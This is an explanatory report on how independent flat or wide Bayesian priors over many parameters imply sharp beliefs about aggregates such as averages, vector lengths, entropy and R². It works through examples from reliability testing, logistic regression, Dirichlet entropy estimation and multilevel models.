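# How Vague Priors on Many Parameters Imply Strong Beliefs About Aggregates

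## What does it mean for a vague prior to be informative?

Bayesian statistics uses probability distributions to represent uncertainty about unknown quantities. An analyst chooses a distribution for the unknowns before seeing the data, called the prior, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the data. Analysts who know little, or who do not want to influence the result, usually choose a flat or very wide prior and rely on the data for the rest. This tends to work with one unknown and a decent amount of data. But when a model has many unknowns and the analyst gives each one a wide prior separately, those priors can together imply near-certainty about a total or an average that nobody considered.

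### The basic terms

A factory buys a part with an unknown probability θ of failing in its first year. Unknowns like θ are the parameters of a model. The *prior* is the distribution an engineer assigns to θ before any testing, here a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. She then tests 20 parts and one fails. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result as a function of θ. It equals 20θ(1 − θ)¹⁹, which peaks at θ = 0.05. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the *posterior*. The mean falls from 0.5 under the prior to 2/22, or about 0.09, under the posterior.

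A *vague prior* is one that the analyst intends to carry little information, usually because it is flat or very wide. Examples are the engineer's uniform prior and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 degrees for tomorrow's temperature. Some vague priors, such as a constant density over the whole real line, are not probability distributions because they integrate to infinity instead of 1. Statisticians call these priors improper.

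Now suppose a second supplier's part fails with probability θ₂, and call the first probability θ₁. If the engineer treats the two as independent, so that learning one would tell her nothing about the other, her joint density is the product of the two densities, called a *product prior*. With two uniform distributions, it is a constant 1 over the unit square. Independence is itself an assumption. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015) objects that nobody has made clear why prior knowledge of independence should count as non-informative, and Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) warn in *To select or not to select*, "Independence is not a safe default".

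A *derived quantity* is any number computed from the parameters. If every machine in the factory contains one part from each supplier, the expected number of failed parts per machine is θ₁ + θ₂. The engineer never chose a prior for this sum, but her joint prior determines the probability that the sum falls in any given range. The resulting distribution is called the *induced prior* (or "implied prior").

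The *prior predictive distribution* applies the same idea to data. It is the distribution of data that the model generates when its parameters come from the prior. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) presents it as a simulation that repeatedly draws parameter values from the prior and then draws data from the model with those values. For 20 tests of a single part, a uniform prior on θ gives every count of failures from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reports the historian Stephen Stigler's reading that Thomas Bayes argued for the flat prior in 1763 by starting from equal probabilities for the observable counts and working back to θ.

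### How to obtain an induced prior

For a derived quantity φ that is a one-to-one function of a single parameter θ, calculus gives the answer through the change-of-variables formula:

density of φ = density of θ × |dθ/dφ|

The last factor measures how much the function stretches or compresses intervals. Where it maps a short interval of θ to a longer interval of φ, the same probability is spread over a greater length, so the density falls; where it compresses an interval, the density rises. For example, if θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and φ = e^θ, then θ = log φ and the factor is 1/φ. The prior on θ is flat, but the density of φ falls from 1 at φ = 1 to about 0.37 at φ = 2.72.

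A sum needs one more step, because many pairs of values share the same total. Let s = θ₁ + θ₂, and describe each pair by s and θ₁. The stretching factor for this substitution is 1, so the joint density stays at 1 wherever both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Integrating over θ₁ then gives the length of the interval of θ₁ values compatible with a given s. At s = 0.2 that interval runs from 0 to 0.2, and at s = 1 it runs from 0 to 1. The density of the sum is therefore a triangle that rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1 and falls back to 0 at s = 2. The total has probability 3/4 of lying in the middle half of its range, between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 1/2 under a flat prior on the total. She picked the two priors to express no opinion, but they imply a mild one about the total, which few engineers would mind holding.

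The effect is stronger in the second example. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the log-odds of an event, η = log(θ/(1 − θ)), which can take any value on the real line. A normal prior on η with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 puts about 65% of its probability on values of θ below 0.01 or above 0.99, and only about 17% on values between 0.1 and 0.9. This is because θ reaches 0.01 and 0.99 at η = −4.6 and η = 4.6, less than half a standard deviation from the centre. An analyst who chose this prior to express having no idea has in effect offered nearly two-to-one odds that the event is either almost impossible or almost certain. The prior favours the extremes because the stretching factor, |dη/dθ| = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), rises from 4 at θ = 0.5 to about 101 at θ = 0.01. Conversely, the online tutorial *Non-flat implications of flat priors* demonstrates that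 a uniform prior on θ corresponds to a bell-shaped logistic distribution on η. The standard deviation of that distribution is only about 1.8.

For most derived quantities in real models, the induced prior has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it by simulation. The analyst draws a complete set of parameters from the joint prior, computes the derived quantity, and repeats this thousands of times. A histogram of the results approximates the induced prior. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of the 65% above would have a standard error of about half a percentage point.

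The tutorial applies this to a simplified version of a research problem from Wisconsin, estimating how many more registered voters in a county would have voted in 2016 if the state had not required identification. The voter file lists 229,625 people who did not vote. The two unknowns are the fraction of them who were eligible at their registered address and the fraction of those eligible people whom the requirement kept from voting. With an independent uniform prior on each fraction, the induced prior for the number of would-be voters is concentrated near zero. About 60% of its probability lies below a quarter of the file, or about 57,000 people.

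### Scale and dimension

These examples mix two effects that discussions of vague priors often run together.

A vague prior can be informative because of the scale chosen for even a single parameter. In the lecture *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, Berger (2025) recalls that using a constant prior was the standard method of statistical analysis for over 150 years, until about 1930. Nineteenth-century statisticians described the spread of a normal distribution by σ, σ², 1/σ² or log σ. A constant prior on any of these gives a t-distribution as the posterior for the mean, but the degrees of freedom depend on which is used, so the same data lead to different uncertainty about the mean.

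*Data-Efficient Generative Modeling of Non-Gaussian Global Climate Fields via Scalable Composite Transformations* (2026) gives a recent example of this effect. A standard deviation τ has to stay positive, so the model sets τ = log(1 + e^η), where η can be any real number. A flat prior on η then induces a prior on the variance τ² that strongly favours small values but has a heavy tail of large ones.

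This first effect comes partly from the choice of scale. The wide normal prior on the log-odds and the U-shaped prior it implies on the probability scale are the same belief, and they give any event the same probability. The analyst mistakenly judged that belief by its shape on the log-odds scale instead of the probability scale.

The other effect comes from the number of parameters, and relabelling does not change it. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, gives a clear example. Each of n quantities has an independent flat prior between 0 and 100, and the quantity of interest is their mean. Averaging is linear, so it does not stretch any part of the scale more than another. The standard deviation of the mean is 28.9 when n = 1 and 2.89 when n = 100, where the induced prior is close to a normal distribution centred on 50. The probability that the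 mean lies more than 10 away from 50 falls from 80% for one quantity to roughly one in 2,000 for a hundred. Plotting the mean on a logarithmic axis would change the shape of the plot but not this probability. Brewer treats the narrowness as an unintended consequence of the flat prior, but grants that modellers sometimes want a narrow distribution.

Removing the scale effect does not necessarily remove the dimension effect. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed building the prior from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter. His rule gives the same belief whichever scale the analyst uses. Berger calls the resulting prior great for a one-dimensional parameter but bad in higher dimensions.

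The two effects can also compound. In a logistic regression with yes-or-no predictors coded −1 and +1, no intercept, and an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1 on each coefficient, the prior probability that θ lies below 0.01 or above 0.99 is about four in a million when there is one predictor. The variances of independent terms add, so with 100 predictors the log-odds for each case has variance 100 and standard deviation 10. This is the same prior as in the earlier example, with 65% of its probability at those extremes, but here the analyst didn't choose a wide prior for any coefficient. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) reports a similar simulation, with 100 data points and standard normal priors on the coefficients. With 2 predictors, the average outcomes of the simulated datasets are spread out between 0 and 1, but with 15 they cluster near 0 and 1.

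A choice of scale that looks trivial can matter more in high dimensions. For models in which one scale parameter governs many unknown means, *Variance or Standard Deviation?* (2026) shows that in high dimensions a prior flat on the variance and a prior flat on the standard deviation weight values near zero differently, and that the prior flat on the standard deviation has lower estimation risk when the signal is weak.

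### Why "noninformative" has no absolute meaning

Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, pointed out that analysts often place diffuse priors on the parameters of a function of interest, and that the resulting prior on the function may be "highly informative, in contrast to the joint prior placed on its arguments". They gave four examples, which Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, reanalysed and found less worrying.

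Part of that dispute is about what "informative" means. Seaman and colleagues count a prior as informative to the degree that it makes some values of the quantity of interest more likely than others. Kamary and Robert reserve the term for a prior that expresses specific, definite information about the parameter. The first definition covers the cases in this report, where nobody meant the prior to carry the information it does. But under that definition, how informative a prior is depends on the scale. The same prior can make all values of θ equally likely and some values of the log-odds far more likely than others.

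Kass and Wasserman took it for granted that no unique noninformative prior exists, and they borrowed an example from Glenn Shafer that shows why. Suppose an ignorant observer considers whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the observer gives "life" and "no life" equal probability, the probability of life is 1/2. If the observer instead gives equal probability to three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets), it is 1/3. The probability changes because "no life" has been split into two cases, although the observer has learned nothing. As Kass and Wasserman point out, this is the finite version of the change of scale. In both cases, a uniform distribution on one description of the problem induces a distribution on another description that is generally not uniform.

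They did not think the paradox very serious in practice, because scientific judgement usually picks out a sensible level of detail. That defence works for Sirius, where there is one question to answer, but it is weaker for a model with a thousand parameters and a dozen outputs, since the level of detail that suits the parameters may not suit any of the outputs. They preferred to speak of "reference priors", which statisticians adopt by convention, much like units of length and weight.

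If every prior is informative about something, the useful question is whether that information is acceptable. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) ask this about data in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*: "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" One can also check any derived quantity by showing the modeller its induced prior and asking whether she would have chosen it.

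An analyst would sometimes accept the prior that her flat priors induce. In a trial that compares two success rates, independent uniform priors induce a triangular prior on the difference, with its peak at zero. *Non-flat implications of flat priors* defends this triangular prior because a flat prior on the difference would make enormous treatment effects as likely as small ones. But the same tutorial concedes that presenting the induced histogram for the Wisconsin voters to readers as a considered prior would have invited trouble. And an engineer with independent uniform priors on the failure probabilities of 100 different parts would have to accept, before testing any of them, a probability of about 96% that the average failure rate lies between 44% and 56%.

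## Why do many independent vague priors produce a confident belief?

A product prior implies near-certainty about the average of 100 failure rates because high and low rates mostly cancel out. An average of 60% would require most of the rates to be high together, but the prior treats them as independent, so one high rate gives no reason to expect another. Similar arithmetic applies to sums, lengths and angles, although the resulting beliefs are quite different.

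### Averages narrow and sums spread

The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n independent parameters, each with variance σ², has standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n gives the average a standard deviation of σ/√n. A rate distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has σ = 0.289, so the average of 1,000 independent uniform rates has standard deviation 0.009. The engineer's prior therefore puts 95% of its probability on averages between 48.2% and 51.8%.

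Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a larger departure. For n independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1,

P(average ≥ expected average + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With n = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the bound is exp(−20), so the average exceeds 0.6 with probability at most about 2 in a billion. For uniform rates the actual probability is far smaller, around 10⁻²⁸. The inequality uses only the range of each quantity, so it must also hold for rates that are always either 0 or 1, which vary more than uniform rates.

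The narrowing also applies to large subsets of the collection. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, points out that an independent prior forces the averages of all large subsets to nearly agree, and asks how a Bayesian procedure would behave if the first half of the parameters had a different mean from the second half. For 1,000 uniform rates, the difference between the averages of the two halves has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The prior probability that the halves differ by ten percentage points or more is about 4 in 100 million. An engineer who knew that the first 500 parts came from one country and the rest from another would be unlikely to accept those odds. The result applies only to subsets named in advance. If she picks the 500 highest rates instead, their average will be near 75%.

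Many models add up n terms without dividing by n, so the spread of the total grows as √n. If the model passes the total through a function with a bounded range, most of the probability collects near the ends of that range. In the earlier logistic regression with yes-or-no predictors, the share of prior probability on event probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 falls from 35% with 100 predictors to 12% with 1,000 and under 4% with 10,000. This share falls as 1/√n, which is slower than the exponential decline for averages. The rest of the prior probability splits evenly between the two ends, so the prior implies that the event is almost certain or almost impossible without favouring either.

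If the individual priors lean slightly in one direction, together they can strongly favour one outcome. Suppose each coefficient has prior mean 0.5 instead of 0, which makes it positive with probability 69%, and all 100 predictors equal +1. The log-odds then have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the event has a probability above 0.99 in all but about 3 draws in a million. This happens because the mean of the sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, n, while its standard deviation grows only as √n.

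Products behave like unscaled sums, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step's probability of success has an independent uniform prior, then the prior probability that the plan has more than a 1% chance of success is about one in ten million. Priors meant to express ignorance about each step therefore imply near certainty that the plan will fail.

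### Lengths and angles

Independent standard normal priors on n coefficients also nearly fix the length of the coefficient vector, √(β₁² + … + βₙ²). The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). For n = 1,000, the squared length is 1,000 give or take 45, so the length is 31.6 give or take 0.7. The 0.7 hardly changes with n, so the relative uncertainty shrinks as n grows. Vaswani's *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* gives a version that does not need normality. For independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and sufficiently light tails, the chance that the length differs from √n by more than t falls at least as fast as exp(−ct²), where c depends on the tails of the coordinates and not on n.

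Little of the prior probability lies near the origin, where every coefficient is zero, even though the density is highest there, because the region around the origin has very little volume. Ritov illustrates this with a uniform distribution inside a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. A random point lies within distance r of the centre with probability r¹⁰⁰, so 99% of the points fall in an outer shell 0.045 thick.

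In a regression whose predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared length of the coefficient vector is the variance that the predictors contribute to the outcome. An analyst who gives 1,000 coefficients independent standard normal priors therefore assumes that this variance is about 1,000, whatever the subject of the study.

Gelman and colleagues use an extreme case to show that such a belief can persist in the posterior. They take a linear regression with p coefficients, a standard normal prior on each, normal errors of known variance, and a single observation. That observation measures one weighted combination of the coefficients, so the posterior is the same as the prior in the other p − 1 directions. Nearly all the posterior probability therefore lies very close to the surface of a sphere, and the probability far from that surface falls exponentially with the number of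 coefficients. Their August 2017 preprint gives the radius as 1, but with unit variances it is √p, or 31.6 for 1,000 coefficients. An analyst who looked only at this posterior would see a precise estimate of the overall size of the effects, but all of that precision would come from the prior. Gelman and colleagues accept the prior if it matches what the analyst knows. Otherwise they call it "just a probability measure in the wrong place at the wrong time". They conclude that checking priors one parameter at a time is not enough.

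The angle between two random vectors also concentrates, near 90 degrees. The cosine of the angle is the vectors' inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For two independent standard normal vectors, the inner product is a sum of n terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √n. The product of the lengths is about n, so the cosine is of order 1/√n. Vaswani derives this result for any independent vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance. In 1,000 dimensions, the angle is 90 degrees, give or take 1.8. In three dimensions, by contrast, two random directions come within 10 degrees of perpendicular only 17% of the time.

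A model might use two sets of coefficients on the same variables, one to describe which patients receive a treatment and the other to describe which patients recover. With many variables, independent priors on the two sets make the coefficient vectors likely to be nearly perpendicular, which amounts to believing in advance that selection hardly biases the comparison between treated and untreated patients.

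### A general inequality

Averages and lengths concentrate because no single parameter can move them much. Li, in *High dimension probability in Data science*, states a general result of this kind, known as the bounded-differences inequality. It has two conditions. The parameters X₁, …, Xₙ must be independent, and an arbitrary change to the i-th parameter alone must change the derived quantity f by at most cᵢ. Then for any t > 0,

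P(f ≥ its expected value + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

Applying the inequality to −f gives the same bound for departures below the expected value. For an average of n rates, each cᵢ is 1/n, so their squares sum to 1/n and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

The same effect occurs with nonlinear quantities. Suppose the engineer measures how much her 1,000 parts differ by the average gap between the failure rates of two parts, over all pairs. Under independent uniform priors, the expected gap is 1/3. Changing one rate moves the average gap by at most 2/1,000, so the chance that it lies below 0.13 is at most exp(−20), again about 2 in a billion. She has ruled out the possibility that most of the parts have similar failure rates, though this is perhaps the most likely case for parts of the same general kind.

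A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the distance its inputs move. The bounded-differences condition is a version of this that measures distance by which of the parameters change. Independent standard normal parameters have no bounded range, but ordinary distance works instead. A Lipschitz function of these parameters has a standard deviation of at most L, however many parameters there are. The length of a vector has L = 1, which is consistent with its standard deviation of 0.7.

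### The probability of an unexpected collection

The results so far each concern one derived quantity, whereas Kano (2026), in *Distribution-Matching Posterior Inference for Incomplete Structural Models*, derives the prior probability of a whole pattern of values. He draws M complete sets of parameters for a macroeconomic model independently from the same prior, but the algebra is the same for M single parameters drawn the same way.

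Divide the possible values into cells, and let π₁, π₂, … be the prior probabilities of the cells. Independence makes the number of draws in each cell follow a multinomial distribution, the many-sided version of coin tossing. Let w₁, w₂, … be the fractions of the M draws that land in each cell. For large M,

log P(fractions w) ≈ −M × D(w‖π), where D(w‖π) = Σ wₗ log(wₗ/πₗ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each log(wₗ/πₗ) measures how over-represented a cell is compared with the prior, and D averages these over the collection. D is zero when the fractions match the prior probabilities and positive otherwise. The error in the approximation grows only as log M, so the probability of any fixed mismatch falls roughly as exp(−M × D). Kano identifies this as a form of Sanov's theorem (1957).

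A uniform prior gives each part's failure rate a probability of 0.1 of being below 10%. In a working factory, we might hope that 90% of the engineer's parts have rates that low. The divergence between this proportion and the prior's 10% is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or 1.76. For 1,000 parts, the prior probability of such a collection is therefore about exp(−1,758), which has more than 760 zeros after the decimal point. Even for ten parts, the exact probability that nine have rates below 10% is only 9 in a billion. The uniform prior favors no particular rate for any one part, but it implies that a large collection will contain nearly equal numbers of high, middling and low rates.

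Kano uses this effect in a method where a setting, M, controls how tightly the prior's overall distribution constrains the collection. He tested it on 30 simulated datasets with a model that left out one of the two shocks that had generated the data. The average log evidence, a score for how well the model and prior together fit the data, rose from −9,129 at M = 1 to −9,028 at M = 50. It then fell to −9,616 at M = 300, where the penalty for departing from the prior's distribution was too large for the collection to adapt. When the model included both shocks, the evidence rose over the whole range. Kano also shows that a fixed set of data does not overturn the concentration as M grows without limit.

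### Similar priors with almost nothing in common

Independence also magnifies small differences between priors. The Hellinger affinity, the integral of √(pq), measures the overlap between two densities p and q. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. The affinity of two product distributions is the product of the affinities of their coordinates (*A general method for lower bounds on fluctuations of random variables*, 2017). If each coordinate has an affinity of 0.99, 1,000 coordinates have a joint affinity of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

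*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a statement about probabilities. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and one minus that distance is the probability they share. For two products of n identical coordinates, the shared probability is at most the single-coordinate affinity raised to the power n, so it falls exponentially as n grows.

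Suppose two analysts give each parameter a normal prior with standard deviation 1, but one uses mean 0 and the other uses mean 0.1. On a plot, the two curves almost coincide. The last column below is based on a hypothetical test in which a coin flip selects one of the two priors, that prior generates a full set of parameters, and an observer who sees the whole set guesses which prior it was.

| Number of parameters | Shared probability | Chance of a correct guess |
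|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 94% |
| 10,000 | less than 1 in a million | almost 100% |

The observer's best strategy is to check whether the average is above or below 0.05. Both analysts have very narrow induced priors for the average, and with 10,000 parameters the means of those priors are ten standard deviations apart.

Ritov makes the point with a smaller shift, from mean 0 to mean 0.002, and 250,000 parameters, the number of pixels in a 500 × 500 image. These numbers are too small to show that the two priors occupy separate regions. The shift equals one standard deviation of the average, so the priors still share 62% of their probability. This overlap drops below 1% at about 6.6 million parameters. Models of that size are common, though, and nobody could say from experience whether 0 or 0.002 was the better prior mean.

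Ritov infers from this that it is difficult, "if not utterly impossible", to hold a genuine view about a thousand parameters. He is responding to a defence of Bayesian methods based on a theorem in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2014). The theorem guarantees that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian estimate approaches the truth for a set of parameter values with prior probability one. This is reassuring when there are few parameters, but Ritov considers it weak when there are very many, because a set that is nearly certain under one prior can be nearly impossible under another that the analyst would have accepted just as readily.

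How much this matters depends on the analyst's question. Even with 10,000 parameters, the priors in the table share 87% of their probability about any ten parameters chosen in advance, but they conflict about the total and average of all 10,000. Instead of choosing between 0 and 0.1, the analyst can put a prior on the common mean. This makes the parameters dependent and removes this conflict, but it does not resolve Ritov's example of the two halves.

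### When concentration fails

The distribution of an average stops narrowing as parameters are added if the dependence between them extends across the whole collection. If n parameters each have variance σ² and every pair has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 1,000 uniform rates has a standard deviation of 0.092, about the same as the average of ten independent rates. If the 1,000 rates were independent, it would be 0.009. If each rate instead had a correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours in a list and none with the others, it would be only 0.013.

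Some of the confidence remains even when every pair of parameters has the same correlation. With ρ = 0.1, the difference between the averages of the two halves has a standard deviation of 0.017, barely less than the 0.018 under independence, because the shared component moves both halves together and cancels in the difference. Ritov shows that this follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the parameters carries no information. An analyst who treats all permutations as equally likely has to expect large subsets to have similar averages, however uncertain she is about their common level.

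Concentration also fails when one component dominates. If one part accounts for half the machines' failures and the other 999 share the rest equally, the weighted average of the 1,000 rates has a standard deviation of 0.144, about what four equally weighted parts would give. The bounded-differences inequality reflects this, since one cᵢ of 0.5 keeps the sum of squares above 0.25 however many small terms the analyst adds.

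With heavy-tailed priors, one parameter can dominate the average by chance. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The average of n independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging more of them does not reduce the spread. Replacing normal priors with Cauchy priors still does not make a large model uninformative, because it implies that some parameters are almost certainly enormous. Gelman and colleagues note that a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 on a standard deviation produces values above 50 about 1.2% of the time. With 100 such parameters, the chance that at least one exceeds 50 is about 70%. Their rule of thumb is that the heavier the tail on one component of a model, the less ambitious the modeller can be with the rest.

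## Which standard priors carry such beliefs?

Vague priors are common in applied work. Lemoine (2019), in *Moving Beyond Noninformative Priors*, searched five ecology journals for Bayesian studies published between 2014 and 2018 and classified their priors. Of the 187 studies, 106 used noninformative priors, 17 used informative ones, and 64 did not mention their priors in the main text. Most vague priors come from a few standard families, several of which imply confident beliefs about quantities their users care about.

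### Dirichlet priors and entropy

Suppose a situation has K possible outcomes with unknown probabilities q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1. The outcomes could be the words of a language, the species in a forest or the firing patterns of a group of neurons. The usual prior for such a table of probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K)^(β − 1).

With β = 1 the density is the same for every table, so the prior is uniform. Smaller values of β favour tables in which a few outcomes have most of the probability. If outcome i occurs nᵢ times in N observations, the posterior mean of qᵢ is (nᵢ + β)/(N + Kβ), so the prior has the same effect as β imaginary observations of each outcome.

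For a fixed β and a large K, a Dirichlet prior behaves much like a product prior. Its probabilities are not fully independent, because they must add up to 1, but they can be generated by drawing K independent numbers from a gamma distribution and dividing each by their total. When K is large, the total varies little relative to its size, so dividing by it is almost the same as dividing by a constant.

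Entropy, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero if one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, if all K outcomes are equally likely. Its unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms. Neuroscientists estimate entropy to learn how much information neural responses can carry, and ecologists use it to measure diversity.

Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2002), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, examined what Dirichlet priors imply about entropy. Using earlier results by Wolpert and Wolf, they gave formulas for its prior mean and variance. In nats, these are

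mean = ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1)

variance = [(β + 1)/(Kβ + 1)] × ψ₁(β + 1) − ψ₁(Kβ + 1),

where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function and ψ₁ is the derivative of ψ.

For the uniform prior, the mean simplifies to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is 6.485 nats with 1,000 outcomes. The variance is (2/1,001) × 0.6449 − 0.0009995, or about 0.00029, so the standard deviation is 0.017 nats. Dividing by log 2 = 0.693 gives a mean of 9.36 bits and a standard deviation of 0.025 bits, where entropy can range from 0 to 9.97 bits. A table with an entropy of 8 bits is as unpredictable as a fair choice among 256 outcomes, yet it lies 55 standard deviations below the prior mean.

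Other values of β move the belief to a different entropy. The next table applies the formulas to 1,000 outcomes.

| β | Usual name | Mean entropy (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform, or Laplace's rule | 9.36 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | Jeffreys | 8.91 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | None | 5.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | Schürmann–Grassberger | 1.44 | 0.61 |

Nemenman and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of the entropy under the prior peaks at about 0.61 bits, when β is close to 1/K, while the range of possible entropies grows with K. When K is large, an analyst who chooses any single β therefore nearly fixes the entropy in advance.

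A small dataset does little to change this. If an analyst with the uniform prior makes 30 observations and gets the same outcome every time, her estimate of the entropy falls only from 9.36 to 9.27 bits, because the prior has the weight of 1,000 imaginary observations. In one experiment, Nemenman and colleagues drew a table from the prior with β = 0.02 and estimated its entropy with β set to 0.001, 0.02 and 1. The two estimators with the wrong β gave incorrect values with very small uncertainties.

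### A prior that is flat on the entropy

Their remedy is to average over all values of β, weighting each by the rate at which the mean entropy changes with β. Each β produces a narrow spike at one entropy, and raising β from zero moves the spike from 0 towards log K. The weighting spreads these spikes evenly over that range, which makes the prior on the entropy nearly flat. Bayes' theorem then applies to β as well as to the table, so the data can shift weight between tables of low and high entropy.

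Nemenman and colleagues tested this mixture on three tables of 1,000 outcomes that were typical of Dirichlet priors with different values of β. Its error fell to about 10% after only 30 observations. Estimators with a fixed β and the entropy of the observed frequencies both had errors too large to fit on the same plot until there were more than 100 observations.

Thirty observations can be enough because repeated outcomes are informative about entropy. Thirty observations form 435 pairs. On average, about one pair will match if the table is typical of the uniform prior, and about 21 will if it is typical of β = 0.02. Nemenman's follow-up paper, *Inference of Entropies of Discrete Random Variables with Unknown Cardinalities*, showed that the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of such coincidences, not on the sample size. It also showed that the method still works if K is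 far too large, which helps when nobody knows how many outcomes are possible. For example, only a tiny fraction of the more than 10 billion conceivable seven-character strings ever occur in printed English.

The mixture removes the confident belief about entropy, but it still assumes that the table has the shape of a Dirichlet draw. The method infers the probabilities of unseen outcomes from the repeats among common ones. Nemenman gives a case where this fails, in which one outcome has probability 1/2 and a practically unlimited number of others share the rest equally. A less artificial test used Zipf's law, under which an outcome's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. With 100 to 1,000 observations, the estimates were about two standard deviations off. The β that best fitted the data also rose from 0.09 at 100 observations to 0.49 at 10,000, a sign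 that no single value described the table.

Later estimators also flattened the prior on the entropy but assumed a different shape for the distribution. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with the Pitman–Yor process, a prior that allows infinitely many outcomes and long tails of rare ones. The Pitman–Yor process fits the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* better than the Dirichlet process does. Like the Dirichlet, it nearly determines the entropy when its settings are fixed, so the paper averages over its settings too.

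Hernández, Roman and Nemenman (2022), in *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation*, examined how both estimators use the data. When observations are scarce, the estimates depend almost entirely on the sample size, the entropy of the observed frequencies, the number of coincidences and how widely the coincidences are spread over the outcomes. They stress that no estimator can be unbiased for every table when data are this scarce. A flat prior on the entropy is a large improvement, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about unseen outcomes.

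Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* that tuning β cannot solve the problem in general. In the worst case over all possible tables, entropy estimates based on a Dirichlet prior need far more than K observations to be reliable, whatever the prior's parameters, which is no better than using the observed frequencies. The best estimators only need far more than K/log K observations, where K/log K is about 145 for 1,000 outcomes. The worst-case standard is stricter than the tests on 30 observations, which used tables that suited the mixture.

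### Sparse tables

A Dirichlet prior can also distort the estimate for a single outcome. Berger considers a table with 1,000 cells and three observations, two in cell 240 and one in cell 876. Under the Jeffreys prior, β = 0.5, the posterior mean for cell 240 is 2.5/503, or about 0.5%, even though two-thirds of the data fell in that cell. The 998 empty cells have a posterior mean of about 0.1% each, but together they hold 99% of the probability.

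If cell 240 kept receiving two-thirds of the observations, its posterior mean would reach one half after about 1,500 observations. With β = 0.001, it would reach one half after the first three. But that prior implies an entropy of around 1.4 bits, so an analyst who adopts it to correct that cell's estimate also adopts a strong belief about the whole table.

### Regression coefficients and explained variance

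In a linear regression, independent standard normal priors on many coefficients nearly fix the variance V that the predictors contribute to the outcome. This belief is easier to judge when stated in terms of R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. If the noise has variance σ², then R² = V/(V + σ²).

With 50 uncorrelated predictors, each standardised to have variance 1, and noise with variance 1, V has a prior mean of 50, so R² is about 50/51, or 98%. The prior puts 95% of its probability on R² between 97.0% and 98.6%. The prior probability that the predictors explain less than half of the variance is around 10⁻³³. With a single predictor, the prior median of R² is 31%.

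Aguilar and Bürkner (2022), in *Intuitive Joint Priors for Bayesian Linear Multilevel Models*, found the same pattern when the noise level was also uncertain. They point out that an R² near 1 usually indicates overfitting in very noisy data, so a prior that favours such values does little to prevent overfitting. The problem grows quickly in multilevel models, where coefficients can differ between groups. Suppose a model of exam results has ten predictors, and the intercept and every coefficient can vary by school and again by region. Each prediction then adds up 32 uncertain terms, although the analyst thinks of the model as having only ten predictors. If each term has variance 1, the implied R² is about 97%.

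Riha and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much adding one predictor changes the prior distribution of a model's predictions. For independent normal priors, the change from d predictors to d + 1 is about 1/(4d²), so the 51st predictor changes the distribution by only 0.0001. The changes have a finite sum, even though the variance of the predictions grows without limit as predictors are added. This helps explain why the growing variance is easy to miss, since a modeller who checks each extension against the previous model would see nothing alarming.

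Narrower priors on the coefficients change the belief about R² but don't make it much less certain. With a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 1, the 50 predictors contribute a variance of about 1, and the prior for R² is 50%, give or take 5 percentage points. To be properly uncertain about R², the analyst has to make the coefficients depend on a shared unknown scale, for instance by putting a prior on R² itself, as *Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* (2016) proposes.

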